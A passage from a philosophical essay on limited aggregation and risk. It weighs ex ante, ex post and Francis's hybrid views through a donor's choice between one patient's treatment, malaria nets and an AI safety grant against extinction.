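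Tomlin identified a further problem with groups containing claims of different strengths. Suppose the threshold is one thousandth, and the donor is choosing between Donald's treatment and nets for just the 1,275 children. The donor should buy the nets. Now suppose that each option would also protect another 10,000 adults, averting 2.9 deaths in expectation on each side.

The claims of the hospital's adults count because the children's competing claims are only 8.5 times stronger. The claims of the charity's adults don't count because Donald's competing claim is 3,400 times stronger. The hospital's side now has 3.9 expected deaths averted and the charity's has 3.2, so the donor should switch to Donald, even though both sides have gained the same thing.

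The philosopher Victor Tadros proposed that a claim might be irrelevant to one competing claim but still count against another, which he calls local relevance. Van Gils and Tomlin turned this idea into a step-by-step procedure. Applied to the donor's choice, it runs as follows:

1. Start with the strongest claim, which is Donald's. About 400 of the children's claims balance it, so set these and Donald's aside.
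2. The strongest remaining claims belong to the other 875 children. Claims from about 7,400 of the hospital's adults balance them, so set all of these aside as well.
3. This leaves about 2,600 adults on the hospital's side and 10,000 on the charity's side, with equally strong claims. The donor should choose the charity.

The extra adults no longer change the result. The procedure doesn't fully determine which claims to match when several matchings are possible. It also applies only to choices between two groups, so the donor can't use it to choose among Donald, nets and AI safety.

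### Who might receive the nets

A recipient's claim has a strength of 1 in 1,500 only if the donor's money will protect 7,500 particular people. A donor to a large charity usually doesn't know who they will be. If the charity could send the nets to any of 500 million people, each has about a 1-in-67,000 chance of receiving one of the donor's nets, which would then lower their risk by 1 in 1,500. The expected reduction in each person's risk is therefore 1 in 100 million, only ten times the figure for the AI grant.

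| People who might receive the nets | Each person's risk reduction | Strength compared with an AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 1 in 1,500 | 670,000 times |
| 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |
| 5 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 times |
| 500 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 times |

The nets avert five deaths in expectation in every row. But with a threshold of one thousandth, the AI claims start to count once the pool reaches 5 million, and AI safety then averts more deaths than the nets, 8.3 to five. That isn't a large pool for malaria charities, since GiveWell's 2026 grant for the DRC should supply nets for about 83 million people. In a pool of 500 million, the AI claims would count even with a threshold of one tenth.

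Counting only children doesn't help the malaria-net claim much. If 17% of the 500 million people are under five, the 3.2 expected deaths averted are spread over 85 million children, which reduces each child's risk by about 1 in 27 million. Their claims would be less than 40 times stronger than the AI claims.

Fischer and his co-author accepted that giving to a charity like the Against Malaria Foundation is rather like picking recipients at random from a large region. They thought each possible recipient would still gain much more than anyone would from preventing extinction, but the margin depends on the size of the region. One critic suggested that donors who take the ex ante view might have to help people they know or a small community, because those people are much more likely to benefit.

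Another critic argued that the view discourages donors from looking for better options. Suppose a donor plans to help one person, then considers two others who need help just as much. If each is equally likely to be chosen, the first person loses two thirds of their chance and the others gain only a third each. A donor who must avoid the largest individual loss therefore shouldn't have considered the other two.

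Steuwer's revision of the ex ante view, on which claims depend on the chances people actually face, offers a partial answer. If the charity has already chosen the villages, 7,500 particular people stand to gain, whether or not the donor knows their names. But if the charity will choose later, the people who might benefit have only weak claims when the donor gives. A donor who waited until the charity had chosen would face much stronger claims, although the money would protect the same number of people.

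### Names and descriptions

The strength of a person's claim can depend on how the donor describes them. A woman in Nigeria whom the donor knows by name might have a 1-in-67,000 chance of receiving one of the nets, while "the person who receives the first net" is certain to get one. If she turns out to be that person, the donor needs a reason to use one description rather than the other.

Francis calls this the problem of designation and illustrates it with a case called Death by Designation. A villain's virus has infected everyone in a city. It will kill Superman and harm everyone else, but each of those harms is slightly too small to be relevant to a certain death. The agent can cure either Superman or all the others. She knows everyone's legal name and knows that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, with equal probability.

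If the agent identifies people by their legal names, Clark Kent and Bruce Wayne each have a claim against a 50% chance of death. The other people's harms are relevant to claims of that strength, so the agent should cure the many. But if the agent uses the name "Superman", there is one claim against certain death, the other harms are irrelevant, and the agent should save Superman. The verdicts conflict even though the virus and the people are the same in both cases.

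Francis answers with his Coherence Requirement. An agent may use a set of descriptions only if it picks out each person who thinks they face a risk exactly once, and gives that person a claim that matches their own assessment of the risk. He imposes this because he thinks limited aggregation rests on looking at a choice from each individual's point of view. He applies the requirement only when the agent and everyone affected have the same information. He therefore leaves Death by Designation unresolved, since Superman knows who he is.

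For the donor, the Coherence Requirement seems to support the weaker net claims. If the charity hasn't chosen any villages, nobody in the pool can say they will get one of the nets, and each would put their benefit at around 1 in 100 million. Once the charity announces its list, the people on it can put theirs at 1 in 1,500. However, the shared-information condition often fails in practice. Families may know that a child is sickly or that they already own enough nets, and charity staff may know the list before the families do.

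Another answer, which Francis credits to Steuwer, is to describe people by how much they would lose. One claim belongs to whoever loses most if the donor doesn't buy nets, another to whoever loses second-most, and so on. This makes the net claims much stronger. If the recipients' risks are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one person will die because the donor didn't buy nets, a 96% chance that at least two will, and an 88% chance that at least three will. So the first three claims are nearly as strong as Donald's. The size of the pool no longer matters, because the chances are almost exactly the same for a pool of 500 million as for a fixed group of 7,500. With a threshold of one tenth, eight of these claims would count against Donald's, and together they would outweigh it by nearly five to one.

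The ranking doesn't strengthen the AI claims. If the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, everyone has a one-in-a-billion claim, from the person who would lose most to the person who would lose least. The strongest net claim is then about a billion times stronger than any AI claim, and the donor's choice looks much more like Curran's choice between dying patients and AI research.

Francis rejects the ranking because no recipient could truthfully say they faced a 99.3% chance of dying. On his view, only individuals have claims, and each individual in the pool faces a small risk. His view would still favour nets over Donald, because it treats a claim against even a small risk of death as relevant to a claim against certain death. A donor who rejects the ranking but keeps the standard ex ante view can buy nets instead of treating Donald only if the threshold is low enough for those small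 claims to count.

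## Claims measured by what happens to people in the end

On the ex post view, a claim doesn't weaken just because nobody knows whose it is. Suppose a cave-in has trapped one of a thousand miners, nobody knows which, and a rescue is sure to succeed. Each miner has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the one underground, but one of them will die without the rescue, and that miner's claim is as strong as it would be if the agent knew who it was.

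The two views can imply opposite choices. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease unless they all take a pill. The pill causes nausea, which is worse for each person than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Ex ante, everyone has a claim against the pill. Ex post, a million people have a claim against nausea and one has a claim against death. On the ex post view, a limited aggregationist who thinks nausea is too trivial to count against a death must therefore hand out the pills.

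The ex post view lets the agent save the 800 New Yorkers rather than Ted, since 800 people will die, however small each one's chance was beforehand. This looks promising for AI safety, because the AI grant's 8.3 billion tiny risk reductions might likewise count as about eight deaths prevented. The cases differ, though, because the New York lottery is certain to kill people. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the AI grant has only a one-in-a-billion chance of saving anyone, compared with 99.3% for the net grant.

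### Three versions of the view

Critics of the ex ante view seldom say exactly what should replace it. Steuwer (2022) distinguishes three possible replacements in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*.

On the actual-outcome version, people's claims depend on what really happens. If this particular $25,000 would in fact prevent the catastrophe, 8.3 billion people have a claim to their lives and the donor ought to make the AI grant. If it wouldn't, nobody has a claim to the AI grant, and the donor ought to buy nets for the few recipients who would otherwise die. The odds are a billion to one that the nets are the right choice, but the donor can't know, and might never find out, because if no catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to tell whether the grant prevented one. Some philosophers, notably Judith Jarvis Thomson, accept that what an agent may do depends on facts the agent can't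 discover. Steuwer sets this version aside because it doesn't help someone who has to decide now.

The worst-hit version gives a claim to whoever has the most to gain in each possible outcome, and discounts it by the chance that nobody will gain anything. The result is the same as when the donor ranks people by how much they would lose. The strongest claim for nets is about a billion times stronger than the AI claim, so this version favors nets even more clearly than the ex ante view does.

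Steuwer objects that this version ignores the size of the catastrophe. The claim to the AI grant would be just as strong if the catastrophe killed one person instead of everyone. On the invented scale from earlier, where death is 100 and a day's mild headache is 0.001, that claim has a strength of 0.0000001, so the claim to headache relief is 10,000 times stronger. If the relevance threshold is one thousandth, the donor should cure one stranger's headache rather than lower the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. The ex post view was supposed to improve on the ex ante view, but both have this implication at that threshold. Someone who accepts it under the ex ante view can therefore hardly object to it here.

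On the conditional version, the agent asks, for each possible outcome, what claims people would have if it came about. In the one-in-a-billion case where the AI grant prevents the catastrophe, 8.3 billion people each have a claim to a whole life, and in every other case nobody does. For the net grant, the possible outcomes differ in which recipients, and how many, would die without a net. This version does take account of how many people the catastrophe would kill. But the agent then has to combine claims from outcomes that can't all happen, and the donor's choice depends on how those claims are combined.

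### An all-or-nothing catastrophe

Curran argues that the AI claims are too weak even when the agent includes everyone who might die. She returns to Arthur, who can fund either treatment for ten dying patients or research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a hundred million people. The research may seem better, on the reasoning that a hundred members of the public will die without it and fifty with it, so it saves forty more people than the treatment.

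Curran rejects this because the catastrophe kills either all hundred million people or nobody, so there is no possible outcome in which a hundred people die, or fifty. Arthur's money has a five-in-ten-million chance of making the difference. So there are a hundred million claims against death, and Curran discounts each of them by 99.99995%. The patients have ten claims that she hardly discounts at all.

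Her chapter on contractualism applies the same reasoning to a much larger risk. In her example, a hundred million people each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove the risk. The same money could instead cure one man who already has the disease. If either everyone or no one would develop the disease, Curran discounts each of the hundred million claims by 99.995%, which makes each one 20,000 times weaker than the man's. On her view, the money should then go to curing him, although the pill would save 5,000 people in expectation.

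Arthur's choice looks very different in Curran's variant with separate risks, where he can count on saving about 50 people. One claim belongs to the first person who would die without the research, another to the second, and so on, and even the fortieth claim is discounted by less than a tenth. Arthur can tell the patients that about 50 other people would have died if he had helped them. Curran thinks this shows respect for the patients, because the claims added together correspond to real deaths.

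The same change would transform the donor's choice. The table shows the chance that each grant saves at least a given number of people. Its last column assumes that each person's risk from AI is independent of everyone else's.

| People saved | Net grant | AI grant, all-or-nothing catastrophe | AI grant, separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.3% | 1 in a billion | 99.98% |
| At least 5 | 56% | 1 in a billion | 92% |
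| At least 10 | 3% | 1 in a billion | 32% |
| Expected number | 5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

If people's risks are independent, the AI grant is more likely than the nets to save one person, five people or ten, so the donor should choose it. Safety work that prevented frequent small accidents might come close to this pattern. Work meant to prevent human extinction doesn't fit it, because if one person died in such a catastrophe, everyone else would almost certainly die too.

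Curran thinks the donor should treat the two grants very differently even though both avert 8.3 deaths in expectation, which many people will find odd. She argues that expected numbers matter only because they usually indicate what will happen, and so what an agent can say to the people who lose out. In the all-or-nothing case, Arthur can't tell the patients that anyone would have died if he had helped them, because he is almost certain that nobody would have. She adds that a person may not let a stranger die just to avoid a five-in-ten-million chance of dying themselves. The AI claims therefore fail the Sacrifice Test ex post as well as ex ante.

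Taken literally, the appeal to what Arthur can expect would exclude too many claims. Someone with a 40% chance of saving a million people can't expect to save anybody, yet few limited aggregationists would ignore the million. So the AI claims have to be irrelevant because the discount is enormous, not just because the catastrophe probably won't happen. The ex post view then needs a relevance threshold as much as the ex ante view does.

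The argument also applies outside AI, where it seems to require a government to treat one patient rather than protect a city of ten million from a 1-in-2,000 risk of a deadly volcanic eruption. Curran finds this hard to accept and suggests that a government can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention by the lives it will probably save.

### Discounting before or after judging relevance

Curran discounts every claim for its improbability and then asks which claims are relevant. She credits the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk with pointing out that an agent could do these things in the opposite order. On the invented scale, the donor's choice then comes out differently:

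| | Discount first | Judge relevance first |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each AI claim when the donor judges relevance | 0.0000001 | 100 |
| Strength of the strongest net claim at that point | 99.3 | 100 |
| Whether the AI claims count | No | Yes |
| Total for the AI grant after discounting | 0 | 830 |
| Total for the net grant after discounting | 500 | 500 |
| Better choice | Nets | AI safety |

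If the donor judges relevance first, the claims on both sides are relevant to each other because they are all claims against death. The donor then adds up 8.3 billion claims, each worth a billionth of a life, and gets 8.3 expected deaths averted, the same as under full aggregation.

Curran thinks judging relevance before discounting has unacceptable implications. Suppose a new flight path over a remote island would greatly shorten many people's journeys but give the island's only inhabitant a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. Most people would allow the flights. But an agent who judges relevance first would compare the passengers' lost time with the islander's death, and the passengers' claims wouldn't count. The agent would have to forbid the flights, however small the risk and however many the passengers. The same would go for almost any activity that could conceivably kill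 someone, including driving to the shops.

This is a good argument against the simplest way of judging relevance first, but Lazar's version avoids the problem. He also looks at the actual harms to decide whether one person's interest is relevant to another's. He then asks whether the competing interests, after discounting, outweigh this person's interest by so much that it loses its standing as a claim. Suppose Xavier has a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying unless many other people each accept a 90% chance of a headache. Death is relevant to a headache, but nobody would have to put up with a headache to spare a stranger a 1-in-100,000 risk, so the headache sufferers keep their claims. With enough of them, the agent should prevent the headaches. By the same reasoning, the airline passengers keep their claims against the islander.

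The donor's choice involves only deaths, which are relevant to one another. On Lazar's ex post view, the donor therefore chooses the option with the better expected outcome, whether the deaths would occur together or separately. That favours the AI grant by 8.3 to 5. Curran is right that the order matters, but the flight path example doesn't show that everyone must discount first.

Lazar calls his ex post view a real contender but doesn't adopt it. He worries about what happens when people take a small risk repeatedly. If the agent faced Xavier's choice 100,000 times, with a different person in Xavier's place each time, the agent could expect one death. Treated as a single decision, the series is a choice between a life and headaches, and the headaches don't count. A health service that followed this reasoning could never pay to treat minor ailments while the money could save a life. Defenders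 of the view would need to explain why it can be right to take a series of risks that would be wrong to take all at once.

Lazar prefers a hybrid, which gives claims only to people whose prospects are at stake but weighs those claims against the harms that others might actually suffer. When both sides face the same kind of harm, the hybrid also favours the better expected outcome. So a donor who followed Lazar would fund AI safety on either view.

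### Steuwer's dilemma

Steuwer argues that no way of combining conditional claims is plausible, whether the agent judges relevance within each possible outcome or across all of them.

Suppose first that the agent compares claims only with others in the same possible outcome. Anne is trapped in a mine, and the agent can either rescue her or cure a very large number of sore throats. If she is alive when the rescuers arrive, the sore throats are irrelevant. But there is a small chance, say 1%, that she will be dead by then. In that outcome she has no claim, so nothing competes with the sore throats and they count.

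If a sore throat is as bad as a mild headache, each sufferer's claim has a strength of 0.001, or 0.00001 after discounting for the 1% chance. Anne's claim has a strength of 99. Ten million sore-throat claims add up to 100, which outweighs hers, so the agent should leave her in the mine. Rescuers can almost never be certain that they will arrive in time, so a limited aggregationist who combined claims like this could hardly ever ignore trivial ones.

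The same thing happens on Lazar's ex post view. When he works out what people stand to gain in a possible outcome, he holds fixed any fact that would affect the result, such as whether Anne is already dead. If she is dead, the people with sore throats keep their claims because no one is competing with them. Steuwer adds that this casts doubt on Lazar's hybrid view, which includes the ex post calculation.

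The problem matters for the donor's choice even though that choice doesn't involve sore throats. The purpose of looking inside each outcome was to find a form of limited aggregation that works under risk. If the method can't explain why Anne should come before the sore throats, a limited aggregationist has little reason to trust what it implies about AI.

Suppose the agent compares each claim with the strongest competing claim in any possible outcome. Anne's claim then excludes the sore throats even in the outcome where she is dead, as it should. But Steuwer imagines that rescuers haven't heard from her for a long time and it would be a miracle if she were alive. The same money could relieve many people of moderate chronic pain, which he takes to be irrelevant to a death. If the agent doesn't discount Anne's claim first, the rescuers must dig for her however small the chance that she is alive.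 This is the flight path problem again, with a possible rescue instead of a possible accident.

The obvious repair is to use Curran's order, in which the agent discounts first. Steuwer objects that the result then depends on how the risk is spread. In one case, ten thousand people are on a sinking ship. There is a 50% chance that one of them is still alive, though nobody knows who, and a 50% chance that none are. The agent can launch a rescue or give a small, certain benefit to a large group elsewhere. Each person on board has a 1-in-20,000 chance of being the survivor, so the agent discounts each of their claims to almost nothing.

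Suppose the small benefit has a strength of 0.1. A claim to it is worth 0.05 in the outcome where everyone on board is dead, ten times any passenger's discounted claim of 0.005. The passengers' claims add up to 50, and the claims of 2,000 people who want the small benefit add up to 100, so the agent should abandon the ship. But if the possible survivor were a single known person, her claim would be worth 50, a thousand times each competing claim. With a threshold of one tenth, the competing claims would be too weak to count, and the agent should attempt the rescue however large the group is. The ex post view was meant to avoid this favouritism towards identified victims.

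The same difficulty arises for claims to the nets. There are 7,500 possible outcomes in which exactly one recipient would die without a net, and each has a probability of about 1 in 220,000. An outcome in which several particular people would die is even less likely. If the donor discounts every claim by the probability of the exact outcome it belongs to, the strongest claim to the nets is worth 1/220,000 of a life instead of 99.3% of one. It is then only about 4,500 times stronger than an AI claim, so with a threshold of one ten-thousandth, the AI claims would count and the donor should fund AI safety. Discounting first therefore makes the AI claims a billion times weaker than the strongest claim to the nets, and so excludes them, only if the donor treats all the outcomes in which somebody dies of malaria as one outcome.

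That seems reasonable, since it shouldn't matter who the victim is. Steuwer thinks a defender of the ex post view should argue for this idea rather than build it into the description of the choice. He also shows that it doesn't always help. Suppose each of the 10,000 people on the ship faces a different harm, from the loss of a limb up to death. These differences matter morally, so the agent can't merge the outcomes. The agent should then launch the rescue if every possible survivor would lose a limb, but not if some would suffer something worse. Net recipients' deaths also differ, because a toddler loses many more years than a grandparent.

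A more modest ex post view would apply only when the claims favour the same option in every possible outcome. It would support rescuing the miner whose name nobody knows, since that person needs the rescue whoever they are. It would not settle the donor's choice, because in one outcome out of a billion the claims overwhelmingly favour the AI grant.

Steuwer concludes that limited aggregationists have more reason to adopt the ex ante view. They could still return to the worst-hit version and accept that it ignores how many people would die in a catastrophe. His argument also wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that Ted and the New Yorkers already refute the ex ante view. That person might see the two sets of problems as a reason to give up limited aggregation.

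### Whether the eventual victim can have the claim

Francis raises a different objection, that the ex post view conflicts with the separateness of persons. He compares three lotteries. In each, the agent can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger.

- **Fair Lottery:** 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets. If someone's number comes up, they die.
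- **Unfair Lottery:** Ted holds 99 million of the tickets.
- **Single-Person Fair Lottery:** Bill holds one ticket, and nobody else takes part.

In the Unfair Lottery, Ted has a 99% chance of dying, and a limited aggregationist should save him rather than prevent the broken fingers. On the ex post view, the broken fingers must also be irrelevant in the Fair Lottery, because there is again a 99% chance that someone will die. But they can't be irrelevant when only Bill is at risk, since his chance of dying is one in a hundred million. After all, people drive others with broken fingers to hospital, even though every car journey puts pedestrians at some small risk.

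Each person in the Fair Lottery faces the same risk as Bill does alone, and the cases differ only in how many people face it. Yet respecting the separateness of persons is supposed to mean judging relevance by comparing one individual with another. Francis concludes that an ex post theorist who ignores the broken fingers in the Fair Lottery has combined 99 million tiny risks into one large claim that belongs to no particular person.

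The natural reply is that somebody will die. In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka argues that an agent should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, not by the chance that a particular person will. As Francis reconstructs the argument, the victim of the lottery will be a single actual person who loses a whole life, even though nobody can say in advance who. This is an important difference from headaches, because no one person suffers all of them.

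Francis answers by asking who has the strong claim before the draw. Suppose Bill has it because his number will come up. If his claim would be equally strong when he is the only person in the lottery, its strength depends on the result of a draw that hasn't happened yet. The agent can't use that result to decide, which is also the problem with the actual-outcome version. If Bill's claim is strong only when others are in the lottery with him, it depends on their risks as well as his own. The same is true of every other ticket holder, so nobody is left to have the strong claim.

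The philosopher Theron Pummer suggested to Francis that if the lottery is truly random, it may be settled that somebody has the strong claim but not who. Francis replies that each ticket holder would definitely have only a weak claim if they were alone in the lottery. If other people's risks can't strengthen a claim, each of them definitely has only a weak claim in the full lottery too. So it can't be true that one of the 99 million people has a strong claim.

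Everything here depends on the rule that a claim's strength and relevance can't depend on how many others share it. Lazar drops a rule of this kind. He thinks a person might have to give up both legs to save enough other people from losing one leg each, so whether someone has a claim can depend on the size of the group on the other side. His ex post view requires this, because otherwise each headache sufferer would compare a headache with one stranger's tiny risk of death, and enough headaches could outweigh a near-certain death. Francis thinks those who drop the rule lose the best answer to a full aggregationist, who can ask why a billion headaches aren't relevant to a death if numbers can make a claim relevant.

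If Francis is right, no recipient has a 99.3% claim to the nets, and the donor again faces 7,500 people with a 1-in-1,500 claim each. Those claims are still 670,000 times stronger than the AI claims, although Francis thinks any chance of death is relevant to a certain death. If Otsuka is right, there is a nearly full claim to the nets, because some recipient will almost certainly die without one. His reply supports the AI grant much less, because there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that anyone will actually benefit from it. Otsuka's verdict on such a grant is uncertain. Francis notes that Otsuka might favour whichever option leaves fewer people to suffer the harm in expectation, which would be AI safety, but Otsuka doesn't discuss a case where probably nobody will be harmed at all.

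## The view that any chance of death is relevant to death

Francis builds his own view around a case he calls Deaths vs Risks of Death. There is a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, and a hundred Texans will certainly die unless they are helped. An agent who knows all of them by name can either remove the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans. Helping the New Yorkers averts 800 deaths in expectation, but the Texans then die, and there is a 99.99% chance that the agent saves nobody.

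Most limited aggregationists would save the Texans. On the ex ante view, each New Yorker's claim is 10,000 times weaker than a Texan's. Most versions of the ex post view also discount the New Yorkers' claims, because it is so unlikely that any of them will die. Otsuka suggested to Francis that a government might still be able to justify helping the New Yorkers without adding up claims, because a policy of saving the greater expected number could be in every citizen's interest before anyone knew who would need help.

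Francis thinks the agent should help the New Yorkers because their claims count. He defends a principle called Small Risks Are Relevant, which says that if one person has a small chance of suffering a harm and another is certain to suffer the same harm, the first person's claim always counts against the second's, other things being equal. If he is right, a limited aggregationist can't dismiss the 8.3 billion claims to the AI grant for being too small.

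### From a lottery to a catastrophe

The argument starts from the case of Ted and the New Yorkers and changes it one feature at a time:

1. A lottery will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers, and the agent can save either those 800 or Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. The agent should save the 800, because the New Yorkers have relevant claims that together outweigh Ted's.
2. The strength and relevance of a person's claim don't depend on how many other people the agent could help along with them, or on how many equally strong claims there are on the other side.
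3. So if one New Yorker were alone in the lottery, with the same 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, her claim would still be relevant to Ted's.
4. It would also be relevant if the rest of the city faced the same risk, even if they would all die together or not at all.
5. It would be just as relevant to the claims of a hundred Texans as to Ted's.

The case of the lone New Yorker lets the argument move from a lottery that is certain to kill people to a catastrophe that probably won't happen. When only one person is at risk, it makes no sense to ask whether her risk is correlated with anyone else's. Her neighbours then join her, this time with everyone facing a shared risk, and by the rule in step 2 adding them can't change her claim.

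Even if her claim is relevant, the agent should save Ted rather than her alone, because her claim is only a ten-thousandth as strong as his. It would take more than 10,000 people like her to outweigh him.

The same argument works for much smaller risks. Suppose a lottery will kill eight people chosen at random from the world's 8.3 billion, so each person has about a one-in-a-billion chance of dying. If the agent should stop this lottery rather than save Ted, and people's claims are the reason, then a claim to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of death is relevant to a claim to avoid certain death. A net recipient's claim is weaker than Ted's, so the AI claims must count against it too.

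### Testing the steps

Most people will accept the verdict in step 1. A reader of Rethink Priorities' argument for nets gave a similar case, in which one missile will kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and another will kill a thousand people somewhere in the world's large cities. The reader thought the agent should obviously shoot down the second missile. Steuwer, unusually, is willing to let a few random people die to spare one known person a serious harm.

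But step 1 also includes an explanation, which is easier to reject. Frick agrees that enough statistical victims can outweigh an identified one, but he attributes this to reasons of well-being rather than to anyone's claim. The rule in step 2 is about claims, so a pluralist like Frick can save the 800 and still deny that a lone New Yorker's claim is relevant to Ted's. He can also say that reasons of well-being are weaker when probably nobody will die. Francis objects that such reasons would make claims unnecessary, but that is an objection to the pluralist's theory as a whole and doesn't prove step 1.

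The rule in step 2, which Francis calls the Individualist Restriction on Claims, is weaker than Scanlon's contractualism. It requires only that an agent judge the size and relevance of each claim individually, and the agent may then add up the relevant claims. Even a utilitarian could accept this, since for a utilitarian every claim is relevant and has a strength equal to the expected loss. Francis describes the rule as the crux of his main arguments. Lazar and other ex post theorists reject it, and Francis leaves them the "friendly challenge" of finding another reason to oppose full aggregation.

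Curran would object to step 4. On her account, counting tiny claims against a shared risk fails to respect people who face near-certain death. The agent in Deaths vs Risks of Death couldn't tell the Texans that helping them would probably have meant that other people died.

It is hard to see why a New Yorker's interest in safety should shrink because her neighbours would die with her, since she gains as much from the agent's help either way. Curran could grant this and reply that relevance also depends on what the agent owes the people who lose out. The disagreement is then about whether an agent can justify letting someone die by citing the risks other people faced, or only by citing deaths that would probably have happened.

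Francis's paper is an October 2024 working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and the institute's listing names no journal. The closest thing to a published answer is Curran's 2025 article, in which Curran thanks Francis for comments but doesn't cite the paper. Otsuka has also defended a contrary conclusion. According to Tomlin, Otsuka explains why an agent shouldn't add up many people's low risks of death against one person's certain and serious harm by using Kamm's principle that some gains and losses are too small to consider when others have much more at stake.

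The argument also conflicts with the most developed account of why some claims don't count. Voorhoeve's test, which depends on the limits of self-concern, excludes the AI claims when they compete with a certain death, but Francis's principle includes them. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore needs another explanation of why headaches don't count against a death. Francis mentions the idea that counting headaches would be disrespectful, and he thinks counting small risks of death wouldn't be. He doesn't discuss the limits of self-concern.

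### Three kinds of strength

A reader of Rethink Priorities' argument suggested a simpler view, on which any chance of death is relevant to other deaths, but headaches and ice cream are never relevant to death. This view would also lead the donor to fund AI safety, but it has the fault that Curran found in judging relevance before discounting. It would forbid anyone to drive to the shop for an ice cream, because the drive slightly endangers pedestrians.

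The reader saw that the proposal needed work. An ice cream is surely relevant to losing one second of life, and adding one more second shouldn't change that. Repeating this step makes the ice cream relevant to losing a whole life. The reader thought the series might break where someone loses enough years to miss an important goal, such as getting married, but suspected that a similar series could be built from goals of varying importance.

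Francis avoids the problem of the drive by denying that a claim has only one strength. He thinks that the word covers three different things:

- **Aggregative strength** is how much a claim adds to the total on its side if it counts.
- **Relevance-retaining strength** is how well a claim stays relevant when it competes with stronger ones.
- **Irrelevance-making strength** is how well a claim can stop other claims from counting.

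Limited aggregationists have usually treated a claim's ability to stay relevant and its ability to make other claims irrelevant as a single quantity. Claims against a small risk of death show why the two might differ. If such a claim couldn't stay relevant beside a claim against certain death, the agent would have to save Ted rather than 800 New Yorkers. If it could make claims against lesser harms irrelevant, it would be wrong to drive a person with a broken finger to hospital, because driving carries a small risk of death. So Francis concludes that a claim against a small risk of death is very good at staying relevant and very bad at excluding other claims.

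He turns this into a full theory, the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View. An agent applies it as follows:

1. Work out each person's expected loss of well-being if the agent doesn't help them. This is both the weight of their claim in the total and its power to exclude other claims.
2. Work out the most that each person might lose if things go badly, without discounting for probability. This is the claim's power to stay relevant.
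3. For each claim, find the competing claim with the greatest power to exclude. Drop the claim if its power to stay relevant is too small by comparison.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining claims on each side, and choose the side with the larger total.

### The two grants

On the invented scale, where death is 100, and with a threshold of one tenth, the donor's choice looks like this:

| | AI grant | Net grant |
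|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 8.3 billion | 7,500 |
| Weight of each claim, and its power to exclude | 0.0000001 | 0.067 |
| Each claim's power to stay relevant | 100 | 100 |
| Power to stay relevant needed to count | 0.0067 | 0.00000001 |
| Total | 830 | 500 |

On the standard ex ante view, the donor would drop an AI claim because its strength, 0.0000001, is below the required 0.0067. On Francis's view, the donor instead compares 100 with 0.0067 and keeps the claim. The donor should then fund AI safety by 830 to 500, as under full aggregation.

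The view also removes several puzzles about nets. Donald, who will certainly die without a $25,000 treatment, has a claim of 100. A claim against any risk of death can count against his, so the donor should prefer nets to Donald and AI safety to both. These preferences don't form a circle, and it makes no difference if Donald's insurer pays. It also doesn't matter whether the charity will choose the 7,500 recipients from a single district or from 500 million people. Each person's claim gets weaker as the pool grows, but all the claims stay relevant and their total is still 500.

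Francis points out other advantages of this view. If a vaccine is in every child's interest in advance, no child has an overall claim against it, so the agent may use it even though it will kill a few of them. He also mentions the worry that almost every act eventually leads, through a long chain of causes, to somebody's serious injury. An ex post theorist might have to conclude that moderate benefits never count, since a serious harm would always weigh against them. On Francis's view they do count, because no particular person's chance of serious injury changes by much.

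The view also answers Lazar's question of how it could be right to take a small risk with someone's life many times over but wrong to take all the risks at once. For Francis, a hundred thousand people who each face a 1-in-100,000 risk have the same individual claims whether the agent makes one decision or a hundred thousand.

The verdict on the two grants is less certain than the principle behind it. Francis gives no priority to identified victims, mostly for simplicity, and says that a more complicated version could give them some. The AI grant averts only 8.3 expected deaths to the nets' 5, so the nets would be the better grant if the donor gave people with larger individual chances over two thirds more weight for each expected death averted.

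A slight change in how claims add up would have the same effect. Francis notes that someone could treat every claim as relevant but hold that a claim's weight falls faster than its size, drawing on the philosopher Alec Walen's idea of weak aggregation. Suppose a claim's weight grew with the 1.05th power of the person's risk reduction rather than proportionally. Each AI claim would lose about half its weight relative to a net recipient's, and the AI grant would be worth about 4.2 deaths averted at the rate that applies to nets. The nets would still outweigh Donald's claim. Small Risks Are Relevant therefore only requires the donor to count the AI claims. Which grant is better depends on the rule for adding claims up and on how much risk the AI grant really removes.

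### Headaches against statistical deaths

A claim to the AI grant has almost no power to exclude other claims, so headaches count against it. At 0.001 each, about 830,000 mild headaches equal the grant's total of 830. If $25,000 could cure a million headaches, at 2.5 cents each, the donor should cure the headaches rather than slightly lower the risk of human extinction. This improves on the standard ex ante view, on which a single headache could make the AI claims irrelevant, but many people will still find it hard to accept.

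It also brings back the circular preferences. With a threshold of one tenth, headaches don't count against a net recipient's claim, because 0.001 is less than the required 0.0067. So, choosing between two options at a time, the donor should prefer curing a million headaches to AI safety, AI safety to nets, and nets to curing the headaches. If all three are available, the net recipients' claims exclude the headaches and the donor should fund AI safety. If the net charity then closes, the donor should switch to curing headaches, even though they wouldn't have funded the nets anyway.

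The problem arises even when the catastrophe is certain. A million headaches still outweigh, by 1,000 to 800, a lottery that is sure to kill eight people out of 8.3 billion. Yet no number of headaches can outweigh saving Ted, and the agent should save the eight rather than Ted.

The philosopher Joe Horton thinks any theory with implications like these must be inadequate. He finds it bizarre to put a known person's life ahead of any number of trivial harms, but to prevent the trivial harms instead when the people who will die are unknown. He also argues that such a theory can't robustly explain the judgment that limited aggregation was meant to capture, that an agent should prevent deaths rather than headaches.

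Francis replies that the cases differ in a morally relevant way. A particular person who is certain to die without help has a powerful complaint if the agent abandons them, but nobody in a lottery has such a complaint. He also appeals again to the rule that claims don't depend on numbers. If one person's tiny risk of death can't exclude other people's headaches, then under this rule it still can't when millions of people each face the same risk.

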